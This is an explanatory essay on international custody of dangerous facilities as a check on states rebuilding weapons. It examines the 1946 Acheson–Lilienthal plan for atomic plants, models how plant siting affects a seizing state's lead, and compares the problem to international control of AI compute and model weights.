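# International Custody of Dangerous Facilities as a Check on National Reconstitution: Atomic Plants in 1946 and AI Compute Today

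## What is international custody of dangerous facilities, and what is it meant to prevent?

International custody means that an international body or a group of states owns, runs or physically controls a dangerous facility, so that the state where it stands does not control it alone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, set out an early and detailed plan for the mines and plants behind the atomic bomb. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Researchers have since proposed similar arrangements for the data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In both cases, the aim is to make an agreement last between states that distrust each other, after each has given up a capability it could regain.

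### Giving up a capability and getting it back

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have signed a treaty and dismantled their atomic bombs, but still have the engineers, the drawings and much of the industry. If either state rebuilds its bombs, that is reconstitution. Ford (2010), a former American non-proliferation envoy, uses the word in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* both for a nuclear power that rebuilds a shrinking arsenal and for the return of weapons to a disarmed world.

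The economist Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that whether a country "has" the bomb depends on how many weapons, of what yield, its government could produce by what date. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. Schelling guessed that India might need a few weeks or less. Disarmament only lengthens that time, and in a crisis every government has to assume that the others have started to rebuild. Whoever finishes first could strike a rival's unfinished plants, or threaten to strike unless the rival lets in inspectors and stops work. Even a government that doesn't want bombs could start building them because it thinks a rival might be about to start and does not want to finish second.

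The same fear encourages cheating when there is no crisis. Ford cites the strategist Herman Kahn, who expected disarmed states to hide a few weapons or components in case the other side was doing so. A few hidden weapons change little when both sides have large arsenals, but Ford points out that they could change a great deal when nobody else has any.

The value of a small lead in the race to rearm is disputed. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling relies too heavily on the idea that a country could rule the world with a handful of nuclear weapons if nobody else had any. If Bollfrass is right, a small lead is worth less and the race loses some of its urgency. Neither view has been tested in practice, because no pair of nuclear rivals has ever disarmed together.

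*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development, arguing that a pause holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks even if everybody complies, because computing power keeps accumulating and a secret project could then reach the frontier where development stopped sooner. Between equally capable countries, the agreement survives only if a cheater's lead would have to be fairly long to be decisive. This is close to the point on which Schelling and Bollfrass disagree. Reconstitution can also begin within the rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that developers who are sure a time-limited agreement will lapse can spend its last months preparing to speed up.

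Now suppose that an international agency runs a uranium plant inside A, the host state. A seizure occurs if A's government sends in soldiers or decrees that it owns the plant. The warning time is the interval between the first visible sign of the violation and the moment A has a usable weapon. If soldiers enter the plant on 1 March and A could finish a bomb by 1 September, B has six months to protest, attack the plant or start its own weapons programme. If A had secretly spent the winter making the other parts of the bomb, B has less time and may not know how much less. Many treaties provide a formal warning through exit clauses, which let a state leave after giving notice. (Four months' notice would be at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.) A state that seizes a plant gives no notice, so its rivals depend on what they can see.

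### Three arrangements, and what an outsider must detect

States that want to control a dangerous technology can leave the plants in national hands and inspect them, ban them, or hand them to an international owner or operator. B's task as a worried outsider differs a good deal among the three options.

Under inspection, A keeps its plant and promises to use it only for peaceful work. Because the plant is lawful, B cannot infer misuse from its existence, and inspectors have to detect misuse inside it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, an operator might, for example, remove material in small amounts over a long period, overstate shipments, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Barnard and colleagues reported an estimate that a single national uranium-separation plant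 of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors, and they expected those inspectors to have to check on people as well as instruments. They concluded that inspection could not work as the only safeguard, though they wrote before anyone had much experience of nuclear inspection. AI monitors would face a similar problem under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) that relies on monitoring, because they would have to establish whether a given set of chips was running an old model or training a new one.

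If the plants are banned, any plant is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for, and B only has to find out whether one exists. Barnard and colleagues thought it much easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to catch a lawful one being run unlawfully. But B must search all of A's territory, and it gets no warning until it finds something, by which time A may be well advanced. A ban also works less well against stocks than against factories, because stocks can be small enough to hide easily. Schelling remarked that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Everyone also loses whatever benefits the plants provided.

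International custody keeps the ban on national plants but lets the useful work continue under an international owner. B still has to look for hidden plants, with some help from the international staff, who work with the technology every day and so are better placed than a pure police force to recognise an unfamiliar version of it. The operator can also choose designs that make theft easy to spot. B must also detect any takeover of an international plant, but it already knows where the plant is, and the foreign employees inside will notice if soldiers arrive.

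Custody makes a violation easier to see, but it may also shorten the work that remains after one. The agency's guards could not hold a plant against a national army. A state that seized it could begin with a finished plant, and perhaps trained workers and a store of material, instead of the empty site it would have under a ban.

### Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them

How much work remains depends on what the plant contains. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain such a reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Every way of making a bomb therefore requires uranium, so control can begin with uranium ore.

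Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that splits readily; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, and the IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. The other route to bomb material is through a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also splits readily. A chemical plant can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel. In what follows, fissile material means enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

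Both routes can be used for electricity and for weapons. An operator who enriches uranium for power stations can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb, and an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium as it generates power. Barnard and colleagues called peaceful and military development "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A state's promise not to build bombs therefore offers little reassurance if that state also owns the plants.

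The IAEA publishes estimates of how much nuclear material would give a state a real possibility of making a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses, and how long the state would take to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| What the state has in hand | Amount that raises concern | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
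| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times are for a state that has prepared thoroughly in secret. They assume that every necessary workshop already exists, that the state has rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and that the non-nuclear parts are ready. An unprepared state would need longer, perhaps far longer. The times also exclude transporting the material and assembling the device.

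The table still gives B reason to worry. If the agency's plant in A holds highly enriched metal, a well-prepared A could have its bomb parts less than two weeks after seizing the plant. If the plant holds only low-enriched uranium, the violation looks the same from outside, but B has at least three months and possibly a year.

### Chips, data centres and model weights

Compute is AI's counterpart to the atomic plant. It consists of specialised chips, which perform very large numbers of calculations quickly, and the data centres that house, power and cool them. A modern AI model is a network of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes an error, until the model performs well. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or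 hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages use less computing to refine the model for particular uses.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips. It requires more than it once did because newer systems improve their answers by reasoning at length before responding. A state that wants to run many copies of a capable model on hard problems therefore needs a great deal of compute, even if it never trains a model.

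Scher and colleagues argue that outsiders can keep track of advanced chips because they are expensive and specialised and because leading AI work needs thousands of them. Chips would then give inspectors a starting point, as uranium does in the atomic case. Peaceful and dangerous uses overlap, if anything, more completely in AI. An operator has to make a physical change to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, but the same racks of chips can train a medical model one month and a weapon-design model the next, with no change a visitor could see.

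The comparison between atomic plants and AI compute is weaker for a model's weights, because they are a file and anyone who copies it has the model. An audit may reveal that a kilogram of plutonium is missing from a vault, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Developers can also transfer part of a model's ability without its weights by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation. A state that seizes a data centre might gain the machines, the model stored on them, or both. It would need weeks or months to train a new leading model if it had only the machines, but it could start running the existing model almost at once if it also had usable weights and the chips still worked. This makes "usable capability", the point at which warning time ends, much harder to determine for AI than for a bomb.

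### Two claims about seizure

The case for international custody rests on two claims, and Barnard and colleagues made both of them for atomic plants.

One claim for international custody is that a state's seizure of a plant would warn other governments. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent". A state that expels an international staff from a plant it had agreed not to own makes its purpose clear. For the claim to hold in practice, other governments must learn of the seizure promptly, agree on what it means, and have enough time left to respond. The IAEA's figures suggest that for some materials they could have too little time, even if the signal is clear.

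The other claim is that a state gains little by seizing the plants on its own soil, because other states have similar plants and stocks within their borders. Barnard and colleagues wrote of the other states that "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". They wanted a strategic balance of sites, with plants and stockpiles distributed so that no state would gain an edge by taking those on its territory. This claim depends on the plants being similar in what they hold and can produce, and on the other states being able to catch up before the state that seized first uses its lead.

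Either claim can be true without the other, since B may see the seizure on the first day but have no plant of its own, or have a plant but hear of the seizure too late. If both are true, B would restore the balance by seizing the international plant on its own territory. On Ford's reading of the 1946 plan, the prospect that other states would respond with seizures of their own is what would deter the first one. If deterrence failed, custody would end everywhere at about the same time, and the race that Schelling feared would begin when every host state already had a working plant.

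## How was the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 supposed to work?

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study possible controls before American negotiators had to discuss them there. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, both scientific advisers to the president; General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee expected other countries to look to the United States for a plan and wanted people who could work on one nearly full time, so on 23 January it appointed a Board of Consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The board's other members were the physicist Robert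 Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric.

The board finished in a little over seven weeks. Its members visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. Barnard and colleagues recalled that they had at first expected only to list alternatives and recommend none. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed Oppenheimer's lead in making an international Atomic Development Authority the centre of the plan. The State Department published the board's 61-page report in March as a basis for public discussion, without adopting it as policy.

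### Why the board rejected inspection alone

The board started from the common proposal after Hiroshima and concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security (p. 4). The proposal was to outlaw the bomb, leave mines and plants in national hands, and send inspectors to enforce the ban.

The board's main objection to an inspection treaty was that it would leave the rivalry between states in place and rely on inspectors to contain it. A state that ran its own enrichment plant would move closer to a bomb even while it obeyed the treaty. Because a bomb is especially dangerous as a surprise weapon, the state's neighbours would have reason to doubt its word, and their doubts could lead them to start secret programmes (p. 8). Governments were already competing for uranium, and the board thought the forces behind that competition were far more powerful than those behind the rivalry over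 oil.

The inspectors would also tend to know less than the people they were watching. They would have to cover every stage from ore to weapon, and every alternative route, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough (p. 6). The technology would keep changing, and an agency that only inspected would learn of changes late. It could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle it had never heard of, and an operator who found a new method might hide it to escape inspection. The board concluded that any controlling agency had to do research itself and be at least as inventive as a potential cheat.

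Good scientists were unlikely to want to be inspectors, because the job would consist largely of auditing and looking for bad faith. The board called the motive the job offered "pathetically inadequate" to the task (p. 7). It later compared the likely recruits with the men who had joined Prohibition squads, and contrasted them with the able young people the growing airlines attracted (p. 18).

Inspectors would also cause friction. The estimate of 300 inspectors was for one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing a gas through porous barriers. These inspectors would question people of every rank, keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working, and see industrial secrets. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and it foresaw a steady stream of incidents in which a government bribed or threatened an inspector,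 or was accused of doing so (p. 7).

The board's point about knowledge is a good one for any fast-moving technology. The figure of 300 is weaker evidence, because the board did not say who had produced it or how. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a committee of the House of Representatives, Wu (1972) traces the board's case to a technical premise, the overlap between peaceful and military work, but classes much of the rest as political, social and organisational. Conant and Groves, who were among the board's first readers, told it that it had played down the need for inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal readily made changes, though Wu judged that the tone stayed negative.

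The board wanted to keep inspection, which it called a vital component of any system of safeguards (p. 5), and to find other measures that would make the inspectors' job small and simple enough to do.

### Six tests for a workable plan

From these objections the board drew up a list of what an adequate plan had to do (pp. 9–10):

- reduce enforcement to manageable proportions;
- give unambiguous and reliable danger signals, early enough for other states to act, alone or together;
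- provide security if it worked, and leave "any nation such as the United States" relatively secure, compared with any other, if it failed;
- develop the benefits of atomic energy as well as suppress its dangers;
- cope with new dangers as the technology changed;
- involve international action and minimise rivalry between states in dangerous work.

The second and third tests bear most directly on the fear that a rival will rearm first. Wu reports that Acheson and Conant thought of the whole plan primarily as a "warning device". Other governments would learn that a state had begun to make atomic weapons in time to prevent or punish it. The board also asked what position each country would be in if the agreement broke down despite the warning.

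The third test is hard to interpret as worded, because countries cannot all be secure relative to one another unless this means that they are about equally secure. Under the board's siting plan, the test would amount to rough equality once the Authority had spread its plants around the world. Until then, every large plant would be on American soil, so under the board's transition plan the test would amount to an American lead.

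The fourth test had a practical purpose. Constructive work would attract able scientists and engineers, who could then do much of the inspecting.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would own and run

Under the plan, the Authority would have a world monopoly on dangerous atomic work and would license the rest. The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing fissile material of suitable quality and quantity, or turning that material into a weapon (p. 26). An installation also counted as dangerous if subtle alterations would let it serve one of these purposes. Each activity was considered dangerous even if the Authority firmly controlled the other two. Uranium mining therefore fell within the monopoly, although ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb.

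| Activity | Who would do it | The Authority's part | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Own or lease the deposits; run the mines and refineries; hold the stocks | 34–35 |
| Enriching uranium; making and extracting plutonium | The Authority | Build, own and operate the plants | 35–36 |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Do all of it | 32, 36 |
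| Power reactors of a safer type | States and companies | Review designs, lease the fuel, visit often | 28, 39, 42 |
| Small research reactors | States and private institutions | License them, lease the fuel, inspect lightly | 27–28, 38 |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No limits on grounds of safety | 27 |

Control would begin with the ore. The Authority would continuously survey the world's uranium and thorium, and its geologists would have the right to return to any region when new knowledge justified it (pp. 34–35). The board expected the Authority to understand these deposits better than any single state, and so to know where someone might open a secret mine. The board also relied on geologists' advice that rich deposits occur only under very special conditions, which would limit the area to watch (p. 14).

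The plan's assumptions about ore proved wrong. Wu records that the mining engineer Searls, who advised the American delegation to the United Nations later in 1946, already doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of ore. In the following years, prospectors found uranium where nobody had expected it. The mistake matters because raw materials were the only field in which the board planned any systematic, large-scale inspection (p. 41).

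The Authority was meant to keep the peace, yet it would have a monopoly on atomic bomb research. The board gave two reasons for this. First, the design of atomic weapons was in its infancy, and nobody knew what further work might reveal. If everyone stopped, their ignorance would be dangerous, and if states carried on separately, the rivalry would return (p. 23). Second, the Authority had to be the best-informed body in the field, or it would not know when a discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. If some new material proved usable in bombs, the board wanted the Authority to find out first (p. 36).

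For licensed work the Authority would rely on property rights. It would keep title to all fissile material and lease it out in denatured form, mixed with something that makes it hard to use in a bomb. A state that wanted a reactor would submit the design and accept visits under the terms of the lease. The Authority could insist on a reactor with no place to insert fresh uranium, and with iron or lead parts that the operator could not remove (p. 39). Visiting engineers would come mainly to give advice, and the board thought they would learn more about what was going on this way than by any direct attempt to inspect (p. 42). The board guessed that a state that diverted the fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons (p. 28).

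The safer reactors would depend on the dangerous plants for their fuel, and those plants would generate electricity as a by-product. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the international Authority, which would have a monopoly on the dangerous plants, would produce roughly half of all atomic power (pp. 28–29).

The board suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies (p. 45). States would stay informed through their licences and their nationals on the staff. The board left most other questions of organisation, finance and compensation for mine owners to future negotiators. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also leaves the agency's form open, allowing for a United Nations commission, an international corporation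 or some other authority (p. 32).

The Authority had little power to investigate a suspected secret plant in a place it had no right to enter. It could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If that body found the reasons adequate, it might then ask the government concerned to grant access (pp. 42–43). The board chose this procedure because it would intrude little on national sovereignty, but admitted that it raised many questions. The board did not say what would happen if the government refused.

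### Making the operation itself illegal

The monopoly would extend the main advantage of a ban to every dangerous step, beginning with mining. If country A opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation, and country B would not have to trace the ore through A's refineries and reactors to show that some of it had gone into weapons. The board called such a mine a "red light" (p. 22) and stated the general rule that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal" (p. 40).

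This rule gives B time as well as certainty. Proof of misuse usually comes only after someone has diverted material. B could detect a forbidden mine or a half-built reactor much earlier, and could object without waiting to see what it produced. Other governments would also find the violation harder to ignore, because the treaty would recognise no innocent explanation for it.

The board also believed that a secret programme large enough to matter should be impossible to hide as a whole (pp. 40–41). A state might well hide one illegal operation by camouflaging it or putting it somewhere remote, but such a programme would need a long series of operations, from the mine to the finished bomb, and many of them would be hard to conceal.

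Suppose, for illustration, that a programme needs five separate operations, each with a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice. Any one of them is a violation, so B needs to find only one. If the chances are independent, all five escape notice only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). But the chances may not be independent. A closed country that hides one plant well will probably hide the others well too, and then the series helps B much less.

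The board was not quite consistent about this. Earlier in the report, it warned that even the vast effort needed to make bombs could perhaps be concealed, and claimed only that suitable measures would reduce the danger (p. 16). It also conceded that the enormous size and power consumption of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature" (p. 23). If enrichment plants became smaller, the argument from scale would weaken. Wu pointed out that the board also seems to have given little thought to a black market in fissile material. A state that bought its material would not need the mines and plants where the board expected to catch it.

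The Authority could choose plant layouts and isotope separation methods that would make its own operations easier to audit, and it could leave a deposit in the ground if the ore would be hard to account for (p. 40).

The plan was much less clear about what other states should do after a warning sign appeared. The board wrote of preventive action by an international agency and of countermeasures, but it set no penalties. The Department of Energy describes this omission as deliberate, because specifying penalties might have suggested that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, insisted on adding penalties.

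### Where the plants would stand

Besides the danger of a hidden mine, there was the danger that a host state would seize the Authority's own plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* discusses this on page 47, starting from the possibility that hopes for peace will fail and some state will again attempt aggression.

The board thought the charter, the treaty that states would ratify to create the Authority, would probably have to include a systematic plan for where to locate the Authority's operations and property. Governments would therefore agree on the distribution from the start. The plan would cover stockpiles, plants that reduce and refine ore, separation plants, and reactors of all types. It had to maintain a strategic balance even if the United Nations or the Authority collapsed, completely or in part, or one state suddenly seized the property on its soil.

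Nothing like this balance existed in 1946. The United States had the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The board accepted that countries which feared the United States would feel safer only as the Authority put similar dangerous operations inside their borders. Although it was advising the American government, the board proposed that the Authority deliberately build plants capable of producing bomb material in countries that did not yet have such plants.

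The board thought a United Nations guard at these plants might be desirable but could be "little more than a token" against the host's forces, so the board relied on the balance of sites for real protection. A token guard may still be useful because a government would have to push it aside openly, although the board did not make this argument.

The board expected the United States to respond to a foreign seizure by taking over the plants on American soil. In discussing the transition, it wrote that the danger signals would give the country time to prepare for atomic warfare "if we take over the available facilities" (p. 57). The plants were meant to supply everyone with electricity in peacetime and also to protect each host country against the others.

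In addition to relying on location, Barnard and colleagues wanted plants designed to be as little dangerous as possible, and stocks of bomb-grade material no larger than sensible economics and engineering required. Where practicable, the Authority would keep its stocks denatured or too dilute for bombs (pp. 47–48). Under these conditions, they argued, a seizure would bring no immediate tactical advantage, and the state responsible would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war (p. 48). It could produce a first bomb sooner than that.

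The board also attached the utmost importance to signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", because public opinion would influence what governments did next (p. 48). Ordinary people would immediately recognise the seizure of a plant as a warning, while a dispute over grams of plutonium missing from the accounts would have much less effect on them.

The board ruled that strategy had to decide which countries received the dangerous plants, because otherwise the physical balance would suffer (p. 48). This had an economic cost, since each plant would produce a great deal of heat and power that might be needed more elsewhere. The host state could choose the spot within its borders that suited its economy (p. 49). The Authority would hand over the electricity, or even just the steam, at the edge of the plant, and the host would decide how to distribute and use it. Countries might bid for the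 safer reactors, which mattered less to the balance. Those short of both coal and rivers would offer more than those with plenty of either.

The board set out a principle here but left others to decide how many plants there would be, which countries would have them, and how to judge whether two plants were similar enough. It promised security to the "major powers" (p. 48) and did not discuss the position of a small country with no plant to take over.

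### Getting there from an American monopoly

When the treaty came into force, the United States would still have all the large plants and all the bombs. Wu recounts that the board's first draft said little about how to get from there to a balance, beyond making a survey of raw materials the first step, and that Acheson's committee insisted on more. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in a single step, the Soviet Union would be stronger. Groves wanted stages explicit enough to show where Americans would stand if another country double-crossed them. Acheson saw the early stages as a test, and the process would stop if other countries showed bad faith.

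The consultants disliked the assignment. They agreed that the change had to come in orderly steps but thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. They gave in partly because somebody else would have written the section if they had refused.

The resulting section separates the steps the plan requires from those governments could arrange as they liked (p. 52). The only large task with a fixed place was gaining control of raw materials, which the Authority had to do first because everything else depended on it (pp. 55–56). Meanwhile, it could set up laboratories, supply radioactive tracers, plan future plants, and perhaps keep accounts of what the American plants produced. Control of industrial production would come later, and control of explosives last.

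Negotiators would have to settle when the United States gave up its ore, its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its bombs, its undiluted fissile material and its weapons laboratory. The board expected some of these to close, some to pass to the Authority, and some to be matched by new Authority plants abroad (p. 56), but it gave no dates. In its cover letter to the report, Acheson's committee stressed that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened, but would have to stop at some later stage that its own government would choose.

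The United States would release its knowledge on a similar timetable. Delegates to the United Nations could not judge a control plan without learning some facts that were still secret, most of them theoretical. Acheson's committee estimated that these first disclosures might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. The board thought that nobody could give a reliable figure (p. 57). The Authority would then receive most of the remaining science when it was founded, the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at the end.

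The board could therefore assure Americans that if the plan broke down at any point, they would be in a favourable position, having lost some secrets but kept the plants (p. 61). Under the same timetable, other countries would have to admit foreign geologists first and would get a strategic balance last. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that the order and timing of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of international control (p. 55). The board nevertheless treated the schedule as a separate problem, which negotiators could solve without altering the plan.

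The board also thought there was some time. It expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years (p. 53), and the plan itself would take "a period of years" to come into full operation. Estimates in Washington of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb varied widely. Wu reports that in 1945 Bush and Conant estimated three to four years, while Groves thought twenty much more likely. The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device in 1949, three years after the board's report.

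## Why would spreading the plants make seizure unattractive, and when would that fail?

When a state seizes the atomic plants on its soil, its rivals need to know how soon it could have a bomb and how much longer they would need to make their own. In 1946 the board proposed spreading the plants so evenly that the rivals would not be far behind. It stated this as a principle and did no arithmetic. The model below uses round numbers to illustrate what the principle requires.

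### A small model of seizure

Suppose that the Authority's plants around the world produce K kilograms of bomb-grade material a year, and that a share s_A of this output comes from plants in state A. One weapon takes Q kilograms, and c is the time A needs to convert the material into a weapon. If A seizes its plants on day zero, finds no stock there and keeps production going at the old rate, its first weapon is ready after

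c + Q/(s_A K)

Other states react after a delay d by taking over the plants on their own territory. State B, whose plants have a share s_B, has its first weapon after d + c + Q/(s_B K). A's lead over B is the difference:

d + (Q/K) × (1/s_B − 1/s_A)

The conversion time drops out because the model treats both states as equally good at making weapons.

If K is 100 kg a year, Q is 5 kg and d is 14 days, all the world's plants together would need about 18 days to make the material for one weapon. If A and B have equal shares, the bracket is zero and A's lead is the 14 days that B spent reacting. If A hosts 50 per cent of output and B 10 per cent, the bracket is 10 − 2 = 8. B's smaller share then adds 146 days to A's lead, making it 160 days, and A would have five weapons before B had one.

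The table assumes a conversion time of 30 days, so that it can show dates as well as leads.

| What A and B hold | A's first weapon | B's first weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of output each, no stocks | day 121 | day 135 | A leads by 14 days |
| A 50%, B 10%, no stocks | day 67 | day 227 | A leads by 160 days |
| A 10%, B 50%, no stocks | day 213 | day 81 | B leads by 132 days |
| 20% each, and both find 5 kg in store | day 30 | day 44 | A leads by 14 days |
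| 20% each, and only A finds 5 kg in store | day 30 | day 135 | A leads by 105 days |

When A hosts only 10 per cent, it finishes more than four months behind even though it moves first. Uneven siting makes seizure attractive to the large host, although it deters the small one.

No distribution of the plants can remove the advantage of moving first. If we add A's lead when A moves first to B's lead when B moves first, the shares cancel and the total is always 2d, or 28 days here. With shares of 50 and 10 per cent, for example, the leads are 160 and −132 days. Siting only determines how A and B divide the 28 days, and an equal division keeps the larger lead as small as possible.

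The board worried more about arsenals than about first bombs, and siting matters more for an arsenal. The part of the lead that depends on siting is n times as large for the nth weapon as for the first. With equal shares, A's lead stays at 14 days however many weapons it makes. With shares of 50 and 10 per cent, its lead grows from 160 days for the first weapon to 306 for the second.

The growth in atomic power that the board hoped for would have made the balance less useful, because other governments would have had much less time to respond to a seizure. If K rises to 1,000 kg a year, a state with a 20 per cent share makes 5 kg in nine days instead of 91. A's lead over an equal rival is still 14 days, but its first weapon is ready on day 39, so B has less than a third of the earlier warning time.

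### Small stocks and denatured material

If A finds at least Q of finished material in the vault, it needs no production time and its first weapon is ready after c. Equal stocks keep the lead at 14 days but cut the warning time from 121 days to 30. If only A has a stock, its lead grows to 105 days. A siting plan therefore has to balance stockpiles as well as plants, and keep the stockpiles small even when they are balanced. If each of five hosts stored one year of its own plants' output, each would have material for four weapons on the day of a seizure.

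The danger is greatest when the material is already metal. A well-prepared state could then finish the weapon parts within the 7 to 10 days the IAEA estimates, while the model allows other governments 14 days just to react.

The board also hoped to lengthen c by adding a denaturant to fissile material to make it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues wrote that this was possible for both uranium-235 and plutonium, and that there was no known way to make an effective explosive from the mixture without first removing the denaturant. Removing it would take considerable scientific and engineering skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. A state that diverted fuel from a power reactor would also have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of its radioactive by-products and build plants to make the weapons. The board based its estimate of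 two or three years on these steps.

The board doubted that anyone would find a way to use denatured material directly, and thought that doing so would in any case take a major effort, but it admitted that future developments might change this. In a statement the State Department published in April 1946, scientists from the wartime bomb project qualified the claim further. They said that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe, and that in some cases it would make weapons much less effective but still possible.

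Denaturing has held up fairly well for uranium. The denaturant, uranium-238, behaves almost identically to uranium-235 in chemical reactions, so a state has to enrich the mixture again before it can make a bomb. The IAEA's allowance of 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium reflects this extra work. But a state that has just seized an enrichment plant has the equipment to do that work. Denatured uranium is therefore safer in a country that only leases reactor fuel than in a vault beside an enrichment plant, and balancing the sites among nations would have put enrichment plants in several countries.

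Denaturing proved much less effective for plutonium. Chemists can remove any other element from it, so the denaturant has to be another isotope, plutonium-240, which builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. This isotope gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and make the explosion smaller and less predictable. That makes a weapon harder to design, but not impossible. The United States exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and the IAEA applies its 8 kg threshold to almost all plutonium, whatever the mix of isotopes. The denaturant would therefore cause little delay for a host that seized a store of "denatured" plutonium, and its rivals would have to rely on the store being small.

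### States without plants, alliances and secret work

The formula breaks down for a state that hosts no plants. As s_B approaches zero, A's lead grows without limit, because B has no plant to take over and would need years to build one. Such a state would have to rely on an ally that had plants, much as it would if the Authority did not exist.

Alliances also upset the balance among the hosts. Suppose five states each have 20 per cent of output, and A and an ally seize their plants together and pool the material. They would finish a bomb about 60 days before any single rival. If the other three also pooled their material, they would finish a day before A and its ally, but they would have to ship fissile material across borders in a crisis and trust whichever of them assembled the bomb.

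A state that regards the other four hosts as a bloc has more reason to complain. It finishes about 54 days behind them even if it moves first, and they lead by 82 days if they move first. To match all the others combined, a state needs half the world's output, and at most two states can have that. Equal shares look fair only to governments that do not expect the other hosts to act together.

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) dismissed a similar calculation. Some advocates of disarmament wanted an international military force strong enough to defeat a coalition of aggressors but too weak to defy the whole world. He thought nobody could have calculated such a balance even with the weapons of Napoleon's time. Dividing plants is easier than comparing armies because output is at least measurable, but an alliance can still change the result suddenly.

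Secret preparation can give one side a lead even if the plants are evenly divided. If A has quietly cut its conversion time to 10 days while B would need 120, A leads by 124 days. A hidden stock also helps. If A already has 4 kg when it seizes its plants, it needs only one more, and its first weapon is ready on day 48 instead of day 121. The United States would have begun with a similar advantage, because its scientists had already built bombs and would keep that knowledge. A state with a complete secret programme would have no reason to seize anything, so B would still have a plant to take over but no seizure by A to signal that it should.

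### Attacks on the other plants

In the model, B finishes its bomb in peace, but A might not allow that. Schelling asked in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, how states would deter one another once they had disarmed. In *Arms and Influence*, he argued that if neither of two enemies had nuclear weapons when a war began, a small difference in how fast they could make them might decide it. The faster state would drop its first few bombs on the other's nuclear plants, which he compared to the king in chess. It could then slow down and negotiate, or win with an ultimatum alone, without having to defeat the enemy's army.

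On this view, a 14-day lead could become permanent. If A uses its first weapon on day 121 to destroy B's plants, B never builds the bomb it would have had on day 135. Schelling added that A might not need nuclear weapons for this, since high explosives, commandos or saboteurs could destroy the plants. A could therefore seize its own plants and wreck B's on the same day, cutting B's share of output to zero before the race began.

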